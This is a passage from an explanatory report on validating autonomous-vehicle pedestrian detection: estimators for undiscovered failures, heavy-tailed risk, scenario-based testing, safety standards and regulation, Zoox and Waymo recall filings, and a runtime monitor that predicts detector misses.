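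The estimate is wrong because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search adapts to earlier results. In the search that began with an adult in light clothes at dusk, no image could combine dark clothes, trees and a half-hidden body until the third round, when one did. An estimate based on the early rounds assumes that later images will come from the same distribution, but the search had moved closer to the failure.

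Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the opposite error in unguided fuzzing, where Good–Turing greatly overstated the chance of a discovery. As a result, testers who used it to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much time as with a better estimator.

This error comes from counting linked discoveries separately. In Lee and Böhme's example, the 100th run of a program enters a rarely used section with about 1,000 pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

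The table shows one run of their experiment on Freetype2, a software library for drawing text. To check the estimates, they doubled the number of inputs and counted how many of the added inputs reached code that no input had reached by the time shown.

| Time | Pieces of code seen once | Inputs containing such code | Additional inputs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
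| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

Counting inputs predicted the discoveries closely, while counting pieces of code gave a figure about seven times too high after 24 hours.

The 2021 and 2026 results are compatible because they describe different errors. Linked discoveries make the estimate too high, even when the test never changes how it generates inputs. Adaptation makes the estimate too low because it raises the chance of later discoveries. A guided test can have both errors, and the net error depends on which is larger. For guided fuzzing, Lee and Böhme combined their way of counting with a correction for adaptation from the 2021 study, which reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

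Both problems can arise in detector tests. A single recording of a street carnival might contain 30 kinds of costume that appear nowhere else. Counting each costume would add 30 to f₁, although the car met only one unusual event. The tester should therefore count recordings instead. An adaptive search may make hundreds of variations of each failure, so few kinds appear only once and f₁/n can be close to zero while whole areas remain unexplored.

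Even a corrected estimate gives only the chance that the search will find something new. To estimate the chance that the system will encounter something in use that the search did not find, the tester needs a separate sample drawn from ordinary driving.

### Heavy tails

How much a clean test proves also depends on whether the remaining risk comes from a few fairly common problems or a great many rare ones. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the two cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In both of his examples, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles.

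| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

When there are many kinds of surprise, each of them rare, fixing about 1,000 problems makes the car hardly any safer. The surprises then follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each rare event adds negligible risk but together they make up much of it. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them.

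The Good–Turing estimate can help a developer tell which case applies. About 990 of the roughly 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind if there are many kinds, but almost none would be if there are few. In the first case, there is about a 99% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) apply the argument to the search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448. If the distribution of these conditions has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be impractical, even if the car handles every known one. They consider a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data and uses it to run 10 billion miles of simulation. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the road data, and the simulated miles don't help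 if nobody has put the event into the simulator.

Nobody has established how heavy the tail is for a particular detector, and Koopman puts a question mark after the term on his slide. His calculation also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. Many rare scenes may share a cause, such as poor performance on people who barely stand out from their background, and one repair could prevent failures in thousands of them. For example, when Resnick and colleagues added training images of one weak group, performance on all the others improved too.

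Generated images can make rare events common in a test, so testers don't need 100 billion miles of driving to encounter each one. Koopman objects that simulation covers only things somebody has thought of. Mütze and colleagues partly address this by using random noun combinations, so nobody has to imagine each object in advance. The combinations vary only the object, however, so they cannot reveal a weakness that depends on an unusual reflection or a sensor fault.

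### The missing statistics of scenario-based testing

Developers increasingly choose difficult scenarios for testing instead of relying on miles of random driving. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that this practice lacks a statistical foundation. They said it has no sound rule for when to stop, and that covering 100% of a scenario list does not give the probability of a crash. They proposed stopping once testers have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

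They also found that neither approach is always better at removing risk. In their simplest model, the system has one flaw that causes a failure in a fraction *q* of ordinary driving scenarios, and the developer fixes it completely as soon as a test reveals it. After *t* random tests, the expected remaining failure rate is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

If the tester instead runs t_i tests of scenario type *i*, each with probability d_i of revealing the flaw, it is

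q · Π_i (1 − d_i)^(t_i).

If a flaw causes a failure in one of every 100,000 scenarios, 10,000 random tests will miss it 90% of the time. Testers could instead run 100 tests on each of 100 scenario types, only one of which can trigger the flaw. If that type makes up 0.1% of driving, the system fails in 1% of such scenarios, and the tests miss the flaw only 37% of the time. If the type makes up 10% of driving, the system fails in only 0.01% of them, and the tests miss the flaw 99% of the time. Scenario-based testing therefore works better for flaws concentrated in rare conditions, while random testing can work better for flaws in common ones.

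Zhao and colleagues also propose a test of whether a simulator is accurate enough to support a claim about risk. The developer estimates the failure rate once from real scenarios and once from simulated ones, and the simulator passes if the two estimates are close enough with high confidence. In their example, 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios give a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones give 2.25%. The calculated probability that the difference is within two percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%, so the simulator fails. An improved simulator with 58 near misses (2.9%) passes.

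In the example, 50,000 further simulated scenarios narrow the estimate to between 2.7% and 3.0%, but that range describes the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are compatible with anything from about 2% to 5%. More simulation cannot reduce the uncertainty about real driving without other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

The comparison is even weaker for serious failures. If a failure occurs once in a million scenarios, a sample of 500 real scenarios will almost certainly not include it. A simulator that cannot produce the failure will not show it either, so the two estimates will match.

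## Releasing the detector and watching for what the tests missed

A developer deciding whether to release a car may have results from thousands of synthetic tests and several million kilometres of driving, but neither is enough to show that the car is safe enough. Developers usually combine the two in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

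For the street at dusk, the main claim might be that the car rarely hits pedestrians in poor light. That claim depends on narrower ones, such as that the detector finds half-hidden adults in dark clothes and that the planner then brakes in time. Reviewers look for weak steps in this argument, and they can reject the claim about the detector if all the photographs in the retest came from one street, even if the detector passed on every image.

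### How much risk is acceptable

A safety case needs an acceptance criterion, which is the highest residual risk at which the developer may release the car. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains, ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify one:

- The developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably possible.
- The car is at least as safe as comparable systems already in use.
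- The car prevents more harm than it causes.
- The car adds very little to the risk of death that people already face.

The standard gives a worked example for automatic emergency braking. A false detection can make the car brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. Such braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers. If the cars in a country drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, they have one every 3 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the limit is one false braking every 6 million kilometres. The zero-failure bound then requires about 18 million kilometres of driving without a false braking.

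This benchmark is strict because not every false braking causes a collision, but it is also lenient because the system will not prevent all the collisions that the calculation credits it with preventing. A missed pedestrian is a different hazard, so the developer has to set another criterion for it and repeat the calculation.

For cars that drive themselves, the same method gives test distances too long to drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggested that about as much road testing is appropriate for level 3 cars as for level 2 cars. Drivers of level 2 cars must watch the road throughout, while drivers of level 3 cars may look away until the car asks them to take over. That amount of testing is feasible, but it does not follow from an acceptance criterion.

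### What the standards require for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 recommends methods such as exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period to evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios. The developer must also monitor the cars after release and check whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to machine-learning components. Developers must specify what their training and test data should contain, look for gaps, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. They must also keep checking this argument once the system is in use.

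UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, requires the developer to argue every claim in the safety case and have an independent assessor review the argument. It sets no required distance or maximum miss rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim to be false. For example, a developer might claim that the detector never loses a pedestrian within 20 metres for more than half a second. A longer gap in recordings from the fleet would show that the claim is false, even if the car hit nobody.

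None of the three standards lets a developer treat a synthetic search that finds no failures as proof that few unknown scenarios remain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* also reviewed the published methods for reducing road testing, found gaps or other serious weaknesses in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving. This conclusion is more credible because Continental, which funded the work, is a car-parts maker and has reason to want less road testing.

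### When regulators accept simulation

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or find on the road. They must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and that its results correlate with physical tests. The UN has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, built around a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

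The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are more detailed. They require the manufacturer to establish the credibility of the simulator, including its sensor models, under five headings: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. For an image generator, the transfer tests described earlier would be evidence of accuracy, and the label checks would be evidence of correctness. A generator that is accurate only in daylight would not be fit for the purpose of testing at dusk.

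Both regulations also require tests with a real vehicle and predate the driving world models of 2025 and 2026. A manufacturer that wants to use such a model therefore has to work out for itself what would convince the approval authority.

The European rules give an indicative acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this through driving alone would take 30 million hours, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 cars driving continuously. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to use simulation.

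How much synthetic results can contribute depends on the claim:

| Claim in the safety case | What synthetic results contribute | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has a certain weakness | images that show it | real images in which it recurs |
| A repair removed the weakness | new images of conditions held back from training | real images and a test of the whole vehicle |
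| The risk from known scenarios is acceptable | a miss rate for each condition | evidence of transfer, and each condition's share of driving |
| The risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable | examples of conditions that nobody had listed | driving or fleet data |

Synthetic results alone can justify caution. If a detector often misses people in generated dense fog, the developer can rule out driving in dense fog without first proving that the detector would fail in real fog too. If that decision is mistaken, some journeys are lost unnecessarily. But the developer needs real-world evidence before allowing driving in fog, even if the detector passed on generated images, because a mistake could kill someone.

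### Releasing in stages

Developers usually release a self-driving car in stages. They might start with a safety driver, then go without one in a small area, and then add more cars, places and types of road. Each stage limits the harm from failures that testing missed and provides data for the next one.

California issues permits in stages. The state's Public Utilities Commission has pilot and deployment programmes, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating conditions. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a larger set of operating conditions for the company's robotaxis on 21 November 2025. Waymo then needed the commission's approval for an updated passenger safety plan.

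A small first stage will probably miss rare failures. Suppose 50 cars each meet a construction zone every ten days, and the software mishandles one zone in 1,000. In a month, the cars would meet 150 zones, with only a 14% chance of mishandling even one. A fleet of 4,000 cars with the same software would meet 12,000 zones a month and mishandle about 12.

The cars in a fleet usually run similar software, so one unusual place can cause several failures within hours. A developer therefore needs to set a rule in advance for when to pause driving. For example, the rule might be to stop freeway driving the first time a car enters a closed lane, before anybody knows the cause.

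### Smoke at a fire scene

The United States has no federal approval test for self-driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects after release. A company that recalls a vehicle must file a report with NHTSA. These reports are the best public record of what went wrong, but each is the company's own account.

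On 20 June 2026, a robotaxi from Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, drove into an active fire scene with no passengers on board. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene and there were no cones around it. After entering, the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator. No one was injured. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles and released an update 25 days after the event.

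Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That wording covers both perception and planning, and Zoox left the field for the cause blank. The car eventually braked and steered, but Zoox did not identify in the filing what the car was reacting to.

The update improved an "existing capability" for smoke, so Zoox had considered smoke before the event. The filing does not describe how the company had tested that capability. Zoox reviewed its records and found no similar events.

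A tester could have generated scenes with smoke, since Waymo's model has produced a tornado and several others can produce fog. But smoke has no clear edge, so a bounding box is a poor label, and the tester has to decide how dense the smoke must be before the car should stop. Smoke also reflects laser pulses, so a test with only camera images would leave out much of what the car senses. The difficulty may also have come from the combination of smoke, a fire scene and no cones, which a test plan can omit even if it includes each one separately.

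Other companies had similar trouble. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). His examples included cars that failed to recognise smoke and flares, and he gave companies until the end of July to fix the problem, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*.

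An earlier Zoox recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), came closer to a simple missed detection. It concerned people lying on the ground right beside the vehicle. After stopping or while moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle could in rare cases drive on "without continuing to detect" the person. This filing does point to perception. A generator could draw someone lying beside a wheel, but a test with single images might not expose the fault. The tester would need a sequence in which the detector first finds the person and then loses them.

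### Closed freeway lanes

On several days in spring 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 events:

| Date | Place | Events | Waymo's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | the same |
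| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | drove between the cones that marked a closed lane |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area events, and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. By 29 June, it had updated every car capable of driverless operation.

The description of the Phoenix events suggests that the cars failed to recognise the closures, though an out-of-date map can also cause that failure. For the Bay Area, Waymo blamed wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which would be a planning fault, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception fault. The remedy changed both planning and perception, so it does not show which was at fault. Like the Zoox filing, Waymo's leaves the field for the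 cause blank and does not describe earlier tests.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, so a pause after the first event, on 11 April, might have prevented most of them. Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, makes this criticism in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argues that a company that put safety first would have started a rapid review that day, and adds that Waymo does not say whether it did. He counts the construction zones as the third problem, after school buses and flooded roads, for which Waymo tried a quick fix and then had further incidents and a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an April flood event in which a Waymo car without passengers came to an impassable stretch of a 40 mph road.

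Closed-lane incidents continued after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

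California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

Wilkins links to the November filing and quotes the wording "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both recognition and response. The November recall also includes a newer generation of the system than the June one, so the two may not have the same cause.

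A generator or a 3D simulator can easily draw cones and closure signs, and Waymo has said that engineers can rearrange the road in its own model. By October, closed lanes were clearly a known hazardous scenario. It is not public whether Waymo generated such scenes, or how its software performed on them.

A detector test might have missed the problem anyway. If the car recognised the cones but gave priority to another hazard, the detector would have passed the test on every image. To expose that fault, a tester has to run the whole driving system in a closed loop and add a competing hazard, such as a car braking sharply in the next lane. The June filing does not name the hazards the cars were avoiding.

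Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A generator could reproduce this with a passing lorry that hides the officer for two seconds. The detector cannot detect a hidden officer, so a fair test has to check whether the rest of the system retains the instruction.

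### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had not done so, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The following month, Topka wrote to Waymo for NHTSA about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented, and asked whether the company had an appropriate software fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

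Waymo announced a recall in December. The company believed that updates it had made by 17 November had already meaningfully improved the cars' behaviour (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had therefore reacted to something about the scene. A planning fault could explain why they set off early, but so could a car that stopped detecting the flashing lights.

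In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. Claims Journal reports that the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed the update.

That is worrying, but it does not show that the update had no effect, because the fleet had driven for much longer after the update than before it. Suppose the cars committed 20 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses before the update and 30 in 60,000 afterwards. Most violations would have come after the update, even though the rate had fallen from 0.2% to 0.05%. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of encounters and violations for each software version.

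A generator can easily produce a yellow bus with its stop arm out. But the test has to be a video, since a single frame can catch the flashing lights while they are off, and it has to continue after the car stops, because that is when the reported failure occurred. A tester who scored only whether the detector found the bus could have recorded a pass in all of these cases.

### Finding out about incidents

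Companies also have to report certain crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order 2021-01. NHTSA (2026) describes a case in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. The child had run across the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to Waymo.

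The scene resembles the hidden-child case in the test plan, but a collision does not prove a missed detection. A child can run out so late that no car could stop in time. Investigators need to know when the child became visible, when the detector first reported the child, and when the car braked.

Crash reports also leave out most missed detections, because a miss usually doesn't cause a crash. The car's own log doesn't help much, because it omits the objects that the detector missed, and searching it for hard braking will not find the drives that ended safely.

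The developer can find such misses by comparing the camera detector's output with lidar data, looking for objects first detected only at close range, or having people label a random sample of recordings. Outsiders also notice failures. Journalists and a school district provided some of the information about the school buses.

The developer can also use each confirmed incident to check the test programme, by rebuilding the scene in the generator and running the software version that failed on the road. If that version passes, the generator may be leaving out something that contributed to the failure, and the developer has reason to doubt earlier passes on similar scenes.

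### Monitoring the detector while the car drives

A runtime monitor checks the detector during use and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, when it predicts a failure. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* presents a monitor that predicts when a detector misses people in images.

The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from inside the detector, YOLOv8. The other comes from DINO, a network that learned general visual features from images without labels. Two small networks turn the descriptions into lists of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and the monitor calculates

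s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

During training, the researchers labelled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it. They then adjusted the small networks so that *s* was high for safe images and low for unsafe ones. On an unfamiliar image, the two lists should have little in common. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to being at right angles to each other, so the monitor warns by default and accepts an image only if *s* is above 0.843.

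The training images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The main test used 2,693 other COCO images containing 10,777 people. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. They kept the same threshold for six kinds of unfamiliar image. The miss rates in the table follow from the paper's recall figures.

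| Test images | People missed without the monitor | People missed in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 35.7% | 15.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar kinds | 70.9% | 65.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor more than halved the miss rate. In bad weather, which matters more for a car, YOLOv8 still missed 29 of every 100 people in the images the monitor accepted. The average in the last row also includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which a car's detector rarely needs to recognise. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results show 71.4% for bad weather and 34.2% on average.

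Even the result for COCO is hard to apply to a vehicle. The monitor rejects images without finding the missed people, and the car has to respond to each rejection. The paper does not report what share of all images the monitor rejected. Crowded images are also more likely to contain at least one missed person, so a monitor could lower the miss rate in accepted images partly by rejecting crowds.

False alarms are also a problem. At ten frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, and a car cannot brake for each one. It could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but then it would react later to a real failure. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds computing time, and the researchers leave measuring the delay to future work.

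The monitor can miss some failures because both networks receive the same camera image. If the man in the dark coat does not show up in it at all, neither network can find him. The monitor may learn that dark streets are risky in general, but a car that slowed down for every dark street would effectively have narrower operating conditions. Zoox's separate impact detector does not have this weakness, but it only works after the vehicle has hit someone.

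A monitor for missed people also cannot detect a planning fault. If a Waymo car detected every cone and still drove between them, the perception monitor would have had no missed detection to flag. A separate check on the car's route, such as a rule against crossing a line of cones at speed, might have stopped it. But that check would have failed if the car had not detected the cones, so a vehicle may need both the monitor and the route check.

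### Whether the recalls count against synthetic testing

These failures reached public roads although generators could have produced most of the conditions. Critics could take the recalls as evidence that synthetic testing does not work, while defenders can reply that they show the limits of particular test programmes. Testing cannot reveal a failure in a scene that nobody generated, and a company's decision to release a car with a known weakness is not a failure of the method.

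The reply is reasonable, but it can also excuse any failure. If every missed condition only shows that somebody should have generated it, no recall could ever count against the method. To decide between the two views, investigators would have to know what the developer tested before release and then run the software version that failed on new synthetic versions of the scene:

| Tests before release | The old software on new synthetic scenes | What this suggests |
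|---|---|---|
| did not include the condition | fails | the method could have found the failure, but the test plan was too narrow |
| did not include the condition | passes | adding the condition to the plan would probably not have helped |
| included it, and the software passed | passes | the generator leaves out something that matters |
| included it, and the software passed | fails | the earlier tests were too few or badly scored |
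| included it, and the software failed | fails | the repair or the release decision was at fault |

The new scenes have to be created by people who don't know the details of the incident, as in the earlier test with withheld road failures. For the Zoox recall, a team would get only the operating conditions and the information available in early June. It would then have to come up with a scene that has heavy smoke, a fire engine and no cones, within a normal budget.

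To test perception, the investigators should also run the detector by itself on the real recording. If it finds the cones and the car still enters the lane, the incident is not evidence about synthetic tests of detectors, although it may be evidence about simulation of the whole vehicle.

Recalls are also a one-sided sample, because they include only failures that testing missed or that a company did not repair. If a programme found 500 real weaknesses before release and missed five, the public would see only the five. To judge synthetic testing fairly, outsiders would need developers to publish how many failures their synthetic tests found, how many of those recurred on real images, and how many failures first appeared on the road. The public filings on these recalls do not contain such figures. NHTSA could request some of them in its school-bus inquiry, since the tests Waymo ran before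 releasing the update are direct evidence of whether it had good reason to expect the update to work.
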